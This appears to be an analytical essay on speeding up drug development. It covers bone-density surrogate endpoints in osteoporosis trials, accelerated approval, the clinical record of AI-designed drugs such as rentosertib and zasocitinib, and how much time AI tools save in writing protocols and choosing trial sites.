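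## Can measuring something sooner replace waiting for the outcome?

Osteoporosis trials take years because researchers have to wait for people to break bones. Bone density changes within a year or two, and every participant's scan adds information, whereas in a fracture trial most of the information comes from the few who break a bone. Since December 2025, the FDA has let companies test osteoporosis drugs by measuring bone density instead. Teslo and Amodei both want more surrogate endpoints like this, but a bad one can lead regulators to approve a drug that doesn't help anyone.

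### What makes a surrogate reliable

A measurement can predict a disease well and still be a poor way to judge drugs. Women with low bone density break more bones, but a drug that raises density won't necessarily prevent fractures. Fluoride is the best-known counterexample, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, Teslo's Institute for Progress case study of bone density. In a major trial, fluoride made patients' bones denser but did not reduce fractures. Researchers later found that it changes the chemistry of bone mineral and makes bone more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to get osteoporosis drugs approved.

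In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should count as valid only if a drug's whole effect on the outcome comes through its effect on the surrogate. Hardly any measurement can meet this standard, because drugs usually act in more than one way. Researchers now mostly compare trials of different drugs, as IFP explains. For each trial, they calculate how much the drug changed the surrogate and the outcome relative to the control group. If the surrogate is good, the drugs that change it most should also help patients most.

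The usual measure of this is r², which runs from 0 (the surrogate is useless for predicting the outcome) to 1 (it predicts perfectly). Here are five imaginary trials:

| Trial | Extra density gained on the drug | Reduction in fractures | Reduction predicted from density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 23% |
| C | 3% | 25% | 32% |
| D | 4% | 50% | 41% |
| E | 5% | 45% | 50% |

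The predictions come from the straight line that fits the five results best, which is 5 plus 9 times the density gain. The average reduction is 32 percent. The squared differences between the actual reductions and this average add up to 1,030, while the squared differences between the actual and predicted reductions add up to only 220. So

r² = 1 − 220/1,030 ≈ 0.79.

Density therefore accounts for 79 percent of the variation between the trials. Real analyses use the logarithm of the hazard or odds ratio and give more weight to trials with more precise results. Researchers often regard an r² above 0.65 as strong, but no official cutoff exists. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke even though the r² for diastolic pressure is 0.58, according to the Institute for Progress.

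Researchers also need to know how large a change in the surrogate must be to predict a benefit. In the example, a new drug that adds 2.8 percent to density should prevent about 30 percent of fractures. But with only five trials, the 95 percent range for the share of fractures prevented runs from about 0 to 60 percent. With a smaller gain in density, the range would include no benefit. The smallest gain that rules out no benefit is called the surrogate threshold effect.

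### The bone density project

Mary Bouxsein and an international group of academics started the bone density project, SABRE, in 2013. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a non-profit that supports the US government's medical research agency, managed it. According to FNIH, the agency and more than ten companies donated data from 52 trials with over 160,000 participants.

In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) analysed the 22 placebo-controlled trials, with 122,235 participants in total, that had recorded both hip density and fractures. The last column of the table gives the surrogate threshold effect, which is the extra density a drug must add over two years for us to predict that it will reduce fractures.

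| Type of fracture | r² using density at 12 months | r² using density at 24 months | Gain needed at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal, found by X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| All that doctors diagnose in the ordinary way | 0.46 | 0.71 | 2.04% |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.07% |

Bone density is a much better guide to spinal fractures than to hip fractures, which are the most dangerous kind. The true link with hip fractures may be stronger than it looks, because the 24-month analysis included only 837 of them. This made each trial's result imprecise, and random error lowers r². But the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.65, so the link could be strong or almost nonexistent.

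In an earlier analysis, *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker*, Black, Bauer and colleagues (2020) estimated that changes in hip density explained 44 to 67 percent of the drugs' effect on fractures. Density would therefore have failed Prentice's test.

On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint. Companies can use it in Phase III trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture. It was the first surrogate endpoint to get through the agency's Biomarker Qualification Program, which Congress set up in 2016 so that companies would not have to renegotiate the same endpoint for every drug.

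*Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) describes limits to the decision. The evidence compares groups of patients, so a doctor can't use it to predict whether a particular woman whose bone density has risen will avoid a fracture. A drug that works in a new way may also need more evidence. For example, a drug that improved people's balance could prevent many fractures without making their bones denser.

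### How much smaller and shorter the trials can be

In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how many participants a bone density trial needs. They created thousands of small simulated trials by drawing participants at random from large real ones, then checked whether the density results matched the fracture results of the original trials. The match improved little beyond about 500 participants. Above that size, at least 90 percent of the simulated trials matched the original result in 9 of the 11 studies for spinal fractures and in all three for hip fractures.

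Fracture trials needed up to 15,000 patients and up to four years, according to Morton in *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*. The Institute for Progress estimates that a bone density trial will need 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months, and could cost less than $100 million. The time estimate is optimistic, because the FDA's endpoint requires treating each patient for 24 months, and recruitment adds to that.

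The first company to benefit may get a shorter trial than that. In July 2025, five months before the general decision, Entera Bio (2025) announced that the FDA had agreed to a single 24-month trial of its bone-building pill, EB613, with hip density as the main endpoint. The following June, Entera Bio (2026) reported positive feedback from the agency on a new plan to enroll about 750 women and take the main measurement after 12 months. The company planned to start in late 2026 and expected the first results in the second half of 2028, so even with a one-year endpoint the trial should take about two years.

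The measurement is also less predictive at 12 months than at 24, with an r² of 0.46 rather than 0.71 for fractures that doctors diagnose in the ordinary way. Vilaca and colleagues conclude that 12 months could be enough, but longer is better. Entera plans to follow the women for a second year, though by then they will all know what they are taking.

Density scans can't reveal side effects such as the strokes that led Merck to abandon odanacatib. That drug increased density, so it would have looked like a success in a density trial. If half of 750 women took such a drug and none had a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 125, by the rule of three. To address this, FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016) proposed larger and longer safety studies, perhaps after approval. Patients would then get the drug sooner, but some would take it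 before anyone knew about its rarer harms.

### Why the project took twelve years

Teslo attributes the bottleneck to scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque process at the FDA, not to "scientific capability". The project's records largely support her.

| Period | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | Collecting the trial data | About 5 years |
| 2018 to August 2023 | Analysing and publishing the data, agreeing on a plan with the FDA, preparing the final evidence | About 5 years |
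| August 2023 to December 2025 | FDA review | 2 years and 4 months |

Most of the work of collecting the data was finding it and getting permission to use it. Some datasets had new owners because companies had merged or sold the rights to a drug, and each owner had its own legal requirements. The researchers then had to convert everything to a common format.

They did this on about $2 million over the whole project, or less than $170,000 a year, while working other jobs. Dennis Black, one of the leaders, told the Institute for Progress that more staff would have made the work faster. Companies had little reason to pay for extra staff, because their competitors could use the endpoint too. The FDA awarded the project $225,766 in 2022 (NIH, *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint*, 2022) and $250,000 in 2024 (NIH, *Planning for biomarker qualification,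 implementation and dissemination for BMD*, 2024).

The FDA was also slow. It took seven months to agree to review the final evidence, promised to finish by January 2025, and missed that date by eleven months. In the meantime it privately allowed Entera to use the same endpoint, although the programme was supposed to replace private negotiations. *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue* (Moser, 2026) reported progress in April, so the FDA may have improved since then.

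But some scientific questions were still open at the start. In 2018 the researchers still thought a drug might have to add 4 to 5 percent to hip density, and their later estimates for hip fractures were closer to 3 percent. They also hadn't confirmed that density was a good guide for drugs that build new bone, as EB613 does, because most of the trials had tested drugs that slow bone loss. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) found in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that the link held for other kinds of drug, but only two of the trials of those drugs had measured density at 24 months. Their paper came out five months before the FDA's decision.

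A larger team could have answered these questions years earlier, because all the data it needed came from trials that companies had run for other reasons. Teslo is therefore mostly right about bone density. Her argument is weaker for new markers, because even with more funding and goodwill, researchers can't pool data that nobody has collected.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA sometimes accepts less evidence than this. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992 during the HIV epidemic, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, which the company must confirm once the drug is on sale. Imatinib reached patients this way before its Phase III trial had finished.

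The record is mixed. A 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in only 20 cases, or 43 percent. Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, often because the drug had improved another surrogate. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting for a decision. In the 26 cases without a proven benefit, the drug may still help patients, since some trials were unfinished or had not been able to show whether patients lived longer. But patients had been taking these drugs for years without good evidence on that point.

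A surrogate that works in one disease can fail in a similar one. Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to IFP. The FDA used it to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer but withdrew the approval after later trials found that patients on the drug did not live longer.

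Approving aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was a worse mistake. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and in 2021 the FDA accepted this as reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Several large trials of other drugs had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow the decline in patients' thinking. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned in protest. The drug cost $56,000 a year, Medicare restricted coverage, and the company later stopped selling it.

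### Will weak surrogates let in bad drugs?

Some of Teslo's readers had the same worry. One commented on Asimov Press that once companies could advertise a drug's effectiveness without checking for it, bad proxies and corrupt regulators would become a huge problem. Someone replied that there was a trade-off, but that if investment rose a lot, they would be happy for some drugs to be less effective as long as patients got more drugs overall.

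That trade is better in some diseases than in others. If a disease has no treatment, a patient who tries a drug that doesn't work loses money and risks side effects, but doesn't miss out on a better drug. A woman with osteoporosis who takes an ineffective new drug instead of alendronate, which is cheap and prevents fractures, could break her hip. Endpoints that give quick results also attract investment whether or not they are accurate, so a bad one could draw money towards drugs that improve only the measurement.

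The worry is least justified for bone density. Researchers compared it with fractures in many trials, and the threshold is meant to ensure that a drug that passes is very likely to have some benefit. The worry is much more justified for older surrogates that the FDA accepts out of habit. IFP cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to compare drugs' effects on the surrogate with their effects on patient outcomes. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong links to those outcomes. If the FDA also checked the old surrogates and dropped those that failed, it could accept new ones faster and still have better evidence overall.

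### What AI can add

AI could have saved the SABRE team time by converting old trial files to a common format, searching for missing datasets, and helping to fill in the separate applications that many data archives require for each study. The data's owners would still have had to agree to share it.

AI can also read images. In September 2025, the FDA cleared OsteoSight, a program that looks for low bone density on ordinary hip X-rays. Its developer checked it against standard density scans, so it can help find patients, but it doesn't provide new evidence about whether drugs prevent fractures. AI might be more useful for rereading old spinal X-rays. The trials in the SABRE analysis used different rules for what counted as a spinal fracture, and rereading the X-rays consistently could make their results easier to compare.

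The most ambitious use of AI is to find new markers by searching thousands of proteins, genes and scan features for those that change before a disease gets worse. But the more candidates it examines, the more will look good by chance. Suppose researchers have outcome data from only five trials and test 1,000 useless markers. About 100 would still have an r² above 0.65, and about half of those would correlate with the outcome in the expected direction. With data from 20 trials, almost certainly none would have an r² that high. A better algorithm could rule out some candidates that make no biological sense, but only more trials with real outcomes can show which of the rest are reliable.

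Bone density usually indicates bone strength, but it didn't with fluoride, because the drug acted on bone in an unusual way. If AI invents treatments that work unlike any existing drug, researchers will have less reason to trust surrogates they validated on older ones.

### Surrogates for ageing

Research on ageing would benefit most from a good surrogate, and Amodei has asked regulators to help develop one, but researchers don't yet have the evidence to validate any. The most advanced effort that IFP describes is PROSPR, a programme at ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. It is meant to produce the evidence the FDA would need to accept measures such as intrinsic capacity, a score that combines movement, thinking, mental health, vitality, and senses such as sight and hearing. The World Health Organization introduced the concept of intrinsic capacity in 2015. IFP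 knows of no other government programme of this kind and expects that validating a truly new marker could take decades.

Much of the difficulty is the size of the trials needed. Detecting a 10 percent fall in the death rate among 70-year-olds requires 40,000 people, so twenty such trials, roughly the number in the SABRE analysis, would need 800,000. Researchers could make the trials smaller by counting something more common than death, such as losing the ability to live independently. Many old trials of heart and diabetes drugs recorded deaths, so researchers could also test stored blood from those trials. But those drugs treat particular diseases, so a marker that predicted their benefits might not work for a drug that slows ageing itself.

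Drugs that halved the death rate would make a surrogate marker for ageing much easier to validate, since each trial would need only about 1,200 people. Researchers would still need results from several such drugs, and from some that failed, before they could rely on the marker to evaluate the next drug.

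## Can AI predict what a drug does in people without more human trials?

A surrogate endpoint lets researchers finish a trial sooner. An AI that could reliably predict a drug's effects in people might let them skip some trials. Companies could drop drugs that would fail, and regulators might accept smaller trials of the rest. Teslo thinks AI won't get that good until researchers run many more small trials in people, because it has too little human data to learn from.

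### The feedback argument

Today's AI systems learn mainly from cells and animals, and Teslo points out that most results in animals don't carry over to people. Improving these systems therefore requires more data from human trials. She writes that this loop between AI and trials is "only as fast as its slowest component, the trial itself".

She wants most of the data to come from small early trials, which she calls learning trials. They finish sooner than the large Phase III validation trials, so researchers can redesign the drug and try again.

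Human data also comes from outside trials. Some people are born with an inactive copy of a gene, and their health shows roughly what would happen if a drug blocked that gene's protein for life. People whose PCSK9 gene doesn't work properly have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and companies used this discovery to develop drugs that block the protein. On the podcast Hard Drugs, Dattani and Trefethen discuss whether AI could find more such clues in genetic data, case reports and doctors' notes. They warn that privacy rules may keep AI from much of this material, and that common genetic tests read only a small part of the genome and so miss many rare mutations.

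Genetic evidence can suggest that a protein is worth blocking, but researchers have to give a new molecule to people to find out whether it reaches that protein or damages the liver.

Teslo's remark about the slowest component is true of a team that redesigns one drug after each trial. But an AI could learn from a hundred trials running at the same time, so its data could grow quickly even if no trial got shorter.

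### What small trials taught researchers about CAR-T cells

Teslo's earlier essay for Asimov Press, *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, gives a detailed example of a learning trial. Critics had told her that making trials easier would turn biotechnology into a casino, with more bad drugs tested on patients. She replied that researchers can use a failed trial to improve the next version of a drug, so trials do more than reveal its chance of success.

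Her example is CAR-T therapy for blood cancers. Doctors take T cells, a kind of immune cell, from a patient's blood, add an artificial receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer cells, and return the T cells to the patient. The first versions killed tumour cells very well in the laboratory, but when researchers began testing them in people in the mid-2000s, the benefits didn't last.

The trials usually had fewer than ten patients, but the researchers took many measurements. A DNA test showed that plenty of the engineered cells reached the blood and then quickly disappeared. Other tests showed that the cells could recognise and kill cancer cells at first but gradually stopped working. Immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal to stay active, and the artificial receptor supplied only the first.

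Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a second signal. In 2011 they reported treating a leukaemia patient with a dose less than a hundredth of that used in an earlier kind of CAR-T trial. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, a therapy based on this work, for children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. In the main trial, 82 percent of treated patients went into complete remission. About 55 to 60 percent survived for five years, compared with 10 to 20 percent before.

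This example only partly supports Teslo's argument. Laboratory tests had not revealed the problem, so the researchers needed patients to find it. But the explanation was already in the immunology literature, so a sufficiently capable AI might have suggested the second signal before the first trial, which could have saved several years. It would have had more trouble predicting how well the new cells would work, since June's group called the response to such a low dose "unexpected".

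Dattani and Trefethen describe a discovery that would have been even harder to predict. In the 1990s researchers tested the drug xanomeline in people with Alzheimer's disease. It didn't do much for their memory, but it reduced their hallucinations. Other researchers later combined it with a second drug that blocks its side effects in the gut, and the combination became a new treatment for schizophrenia.

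### Binding a target and helping a patient

Binding to its target is only one of several things a drug has to do. The first CAR-T cells bound to cancer cells and killed them, but did patients little lasting good. AI has made some of its clearest progress on binding. In Asterisk's published debate *AI After Drug Development*, one participant argues that AI models can now design proteins that bind to receptors that were hard to target with older laboratory methods. That gives researchers more drugs to test.

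Suppose a drug has to bind its target, reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, change the course of the disease and avoid serious harm. If it has an 80 percent chance of doing each, its chance of doing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. An AI that made binding certain would raise this to only 41 percent. To get close to 100 percent, the AI would have to improve every step, including those researchers have the least data on.

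The AI publication Transformer argues that problems about molecules are the easiest for AI to solve but the furthest removed from disease. A few diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, have a single molecular cause, but most cancers, heart disease and Alzheimer's do not, so even a perfect molecule may block a target that turns out not to matter to the disease.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

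The FDA has not yet fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked on 18 November 2026. The agency is due to decide on the leading candidate in early 2027.

The answer depends partly on what counts as an AI drug, because the FDA has no such category. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, describes some drugs for which AI proposed both the target protein and the molecule to act on it, and others for which AI only sped up a search that chemists were already doing.

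The best-known success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published in 2024. They looked only at companies founded around AI. IntuitionLabs also describes two later counts, one from an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and one from Medspark, an industry tracker.

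| Count | What it includes | Drugs in trials | Finished Phase I | Finished Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, to the end of 2023 | Molecules from companies founded around AI | 75 since 2015 | 24, of which 21 succeeded | About 10, of which about 4 succeeded |
| ASCO abstract, December 2025 | Drugs for which AI helped to choose the target, design the molecule or plan the trial | 117 | 60 | 8 |
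| Medspark, early 2026 | Programmes that Medspark classes as AI-designed | More than 173 | Not given | Not given |

The ASCO abstract gives the number of drugs that had finished each phase, whether or not they succeeded. Its figure of 8 out of 117 is not a 7 percent success rate, because many of the drugs were still in earlier trials. The abstract also reports fewer drugs that had finished Phase II than BCG did two years earlier, although its definition seems broader. The two counts are too different to show a trend.

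The BCG sample was small. *Redefining drug discovery* reports 21 successes among 24 molecules in Phase I. That is 88 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 96 percent. Even the low end is above the 63 percent in Getz's figures for the whole industry. For Phase II, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* mentions only ten completed trials, presumably Phase II since 24 molecules had finished Phase I. Four successes in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from 17 to 69 percent.

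Even the normal success rate for Phase II is uncertain. BCG considered 40 percent about normal, while BioSpace reported an industry average of 29 percent, close to Getz's 31. If AI drugs really succeed 88 percent of the time in Phase I and 40 percent in Phase II, and do no better than others in Phase III, about 20 percent of them will get through all three phases, compared with 11 percent of ordinary drugs. That would be a large improvement, but most would still fail.

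*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems good at predicting. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. But AI may not fully explain the good Phase I results. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems.

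Some failures fit this explanation. The British company BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target for an eczema drug, BEN-2293. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among the setbacks. According to IntuitionLabs, Verge expected a marker of nerve damage to fall, but it rose.

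AI hasn't solved drug safety either. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with computer simulations, stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after the drug killed two patients in Phase I.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the best test of AI's ability to find a drug from scratch. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company says in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to having a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. That would save about one and a half to three years before the first trial in people.

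In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

With about 18 patients in each group, that difference of 119 millilitres is very uncertain. The 95 percent range for the high-dose group alone runs from 10.9 to 185.9. If results in the placebo group varied as much, the range for the difference would run from about zero to 240. Only 67 percent of the high-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88 percent on the placebo, and seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an older drug for the disease.

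The first patient in the Phase III trial took the drug in September 2026. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for a year with rentosertib or a placebo. According to the trial registry, the main results are expected in October 2029, 37 months after the start. AI may have found rentosertib unusually quickly, but the trial's expected duration and its seven or so patients per site are about average for Phase III.

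Amodei could answer that rentosertib's effect isn't large enough to test his forecast. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is a better test because its effect is very large and appears quickly. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. About ten patients per group would have been enough to detect that difference, according to the formula for yes-or-no outcomes.

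Yet chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. Even with a large effect, a 16-week endpoint and Priority Review, the drug will have taken about seven years to reach a decision. We can't tell from one case how much of that time was necessary, and psoriasis is not an emergency. But people take psoriasis drugs for years, so regulators want long-term safety data however well the drugs work.

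Whether AI designed zasocitinib is also debatable. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

A third drug has reached Phase III. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would need only every six months. The company is running two trials with 786 people each. AIAIAI.FYI lists the first patient's dose in January 2026 and the end of recruitment in the first half of 2028, so finding the patients should take about two years, even though AI helped to make the drug.

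Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet set up to design drugs with AI, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By the end of July it had not named a drug candidate or treated a patient, according to IntuitionLabs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he said he expected them by the end of that year. Isomorphic therefore had no patient results to show whether its more advanced models predict human outcomes any better.

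### Laboratory models and simulations

Researchers can try to make up for the shortage of human data by building better substitutes for the human body. An organ chip is a small device with channels where living human cells grow while fluid flows past them, much as blood does. In 2022, Lorna Ewart and colleagues at Emulate, which makes such chips, tested a liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects in people were already known. It flagged 87 percent of the drugs that harm the liver and none of the harmless ones.

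That result is impressive because some of the harmful drugs had looked safe in animals. But 27 drugs are too few to establish that the chip never raises a false alarm. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be more than 11 percent. A liver chip also has no brain or immune system and hasn't aged for decades, so it can't show whether a drug slows dementia.

Computer models have done well on similarly narrow questions. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated how 62 drugs affect human heart cells. Their predictions of which drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms were 89 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for tests on rabbits. Other models simulate how the body absorbs a drug and breaks it down. The FDA sometimes accepts these simulations instead of a separate human study of how two drugs interact.

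American law has become more open to such methods. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of automatic insulin pumps. A 2022 change in the law lets companies use cell tests, organ chips or computer models instead of animals to support a drug's first human trial. These changes mostly affect the work before a drug reaches people. They may get a drug into Phase I sooner, and a better toxicity test may keep some dangerous drugs out, but the changes don't replace the trials that show whether a drug works.

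Regulators have gone further with biosimilars, close copies of complex biological drugs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi explain that laboratory tests can compare a copy with the original so precisely that another trial of the copy's benefits may add little. Niazi has long argued for dropping such trials, and the FDA increasingly agrees.

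Biosimilars are an exception that fits Teslo's argument, because researchers have already tested the original drug in people and developers only have to show that the copy is the same. For a new type of Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target nobody has tested in humans, Epstein and Niazi write, "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial". They want regulators to say what each required study is meant to find out, and to accept a model wherever it can provide that information reliably.

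### A much more capable AI

In a comment on Asimov Press, one of Teslo's readers objected that Amodei has in mind a different kind of AI from the existing systems discussed so far. The reader argued that an AI as capable as the best scientists would need no more data to design a drug than they do. It might also invent much faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If it could cure a disease in a system that gives results 100 times faster than a trial, with 99 percent certainty that the cure would work in people, the trials might take only a couple of years.

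Someone answered that John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, would have been no better at discovering drugs than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today. The reader replied that von Neumann helped develop the computer, which has since contributed to many medical discoveries. A very intelligent AI could likewise find better methods instead of just using current ones faster.

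This is a serious objection to Teslo's argument, and Amodei relies on the same idea when he hopes for better laboratory models and simulations. Teslo shows that today's data are too poor for near-certain predictions, but not that trials are the only way to improve them. The development of CAR-T therapy also suggests that a capable scientist can learn a great deal from a few patients, so an AI that reasons well may not need the huge datasets that current systems need.

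Emilia Javorsky takes the opposing view in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. She argues that AI excels where it has complete rules or plentiful data, as in chess, and that medicine offers neither. Diseases progress at their own pace, and researchers can't learn a treatment's long-term effects before patients live through them.

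Javorsky also points out that the world already has many brilliant scientists. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days in 2020, yet the number of new drugs the FDA approves each year has not greatly increased. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because more published papers are not the same as more intelligence, and no scientist can read more than a tiny fraction of them. An AI that could read and connect them all would be doing something no scientist can do.

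According to a summary of her essay, *AI vs Cancer*, simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with computer chips covering the Earth. That may be true of a simulation that follows every molecule, but a useful model can leave out most of the detail. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, because it learned from many shapes that scientists had measured.

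Transformer notes that cancer researchers have no collection of data comparable to the one AlphaFold learned from, and that much of the data they need could accumulate only as fast as people age. A more capable AI might design better sensors and could learn from old blood samples and medical records, but it could not collect twenty years of side-effect data on a drug invented last year.

Javorsky, like Amodei, has something to promote. She thinks existing medical AI already helps with drug discovery, toxicity prediction and running trials, and she wants more money to go there instead of into superintelligence. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her, described her argument as a warning that companies use a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race.

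Trefethen takes both sides seriously. He says many of his friends in San Francisco think AI will soon learn how to prevent most illness, while people who have worked on drugs tend to think biology is too complicated for that. As he describes the second view, the main obstacles are toxicity and other unintended effects, the expense of trials, the difficulty of manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that don't get drugs to the people who need them. Better prediction would help most with toxicity and would reduce the expense of trials by preventing failures, but it would not solve the problems with manufacturing or health systems.

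### How anyone would know that the AI was right

Even a very capable AI would have to earn regulators' trust, and the reader's figure of 99 percent certainty is hard to reach because most drugs that enter trials fail. At the usual success rate of about 10 percent, 100 of every 1,000 drugs that enter trials work and 900 don't. If an AI classifies both kinds correctly 90 percent of the time, it predicts success for 90 of the drugs that work and 90 of those that don't, so a drug it predicts will work has only a 50 percent chance of working.

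| How often the AI judges a drug correctly | Good drugs it approves | Bad drugs it approves | Chance that an approved drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.9 | 99% |

For a prediction about a drug to be 99 percent certain, the AI could therefore misjudge only about one drug in a thousand. If AI also designed better drugs, so that half of them were good, judging 99 percent of drugs correctly would be enough.

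Somebody would then have to check the AI's predictions against results in people. By the rule of three, about 300 correct predictions in a row would be needed to be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the drugs the AI approves will fail. At its 2025 pace of 46 approvals a year, the FDA would need more than six years to approve 300 new drugs. A regulator could accept less certainty, especially for a fatal disease, but would still need a record of predictions to judge.

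Researchers could build up that record faster by testing an AI on old trials, giving it only what a company knew before a trial began and asking it to predict the result. But if the AI was trained on the medical literature, its training data may already include the result. Unpublished trials would avoid this problem. The FDA's confidential files on failed drugs, which Teslo has written about, would be especially useful because they contain the kind of failure an AI needs to recognise.

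Such a test would be most informative about drugs that resemble old ones. An AI might predict the trial results of another psoriasis pill very well and still be wrong about the first drug to slow ageing, because there would be no earlier trials of that kind of treatment to check its reasoning against. Regulators could reasonably ask for a smaller trial of the psoriasis pill, but they would have much less reason to trust a prediction about the ageing drug, however intelligent the AI was.

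## How much trial time do AI tools save now?

Companies already use AI to write documents, choose hospitals, find patients and check data, none of which requires an AI that can predict a drug's effects. Teslo accepts that these tools help "at the margins", but she thinks that without deep regulatory reform they are "unlikely to shrink trial timelines or costs at scale". To test her claim about timelines, we need to know how many months the tools take off a whole trial, because saving time on one task shortens a trial only if the next step was waiting for it.

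### Writing protocols and reports

A language model can draft a new trial protocol from a company's earlier results and the protocols of similar trials. After the trial, it can turn tables of results into a report. People still have to check the text, because it sometimes contains made-up facts.

In Amodei's example, Claude's help with the trial report saved only about eight weeks in a process that takes almost four years. Help with a protocol may save less, because people spend much of that time in meetings deciding what the trial should do. Drug Discovery News similarly argues that drafting tools help with workflow but don't relieve the main bottleneck, recruitment.

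AI could save more time by improving the protocol than by writing it faster. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes AutoTrial, a language model that proposes conditions for taking part in a trial and gives reasons for them. Researchers use another system, Trial Pathfinder, to estimate from past patients' records how looser conditions would have changed a trial's results.

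The average Phase III protocol has 35 such conditions. Suppose each rules out 2 percent of the patients who meet all the others. About 49 percent of patients would then qualify (0.98³⁵). If the company dropped ten unnecessary conditions, 60 percent would qualify, and recruitment could take 13 months instead of 16. A person still has to decide which conditions protect patients, and nobody has shown a saving like this in a real trial.

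### Choosing hospitals

To choose trial sites, a company can give an AI tool records of how many patients each hospital enrolled in earlier trials and how many patients with the disease each one treats now. The tool ranks the hospitals, and staff then check whether the highest-ranked ones have the time, equipment and interest to take part.

There is little published evidence on how well this works. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) cites a review of 108 papers on machine learning in trials. Only two used it to choose sites, while 93 used it to analyse data, which mostly happens after the patients have finished.

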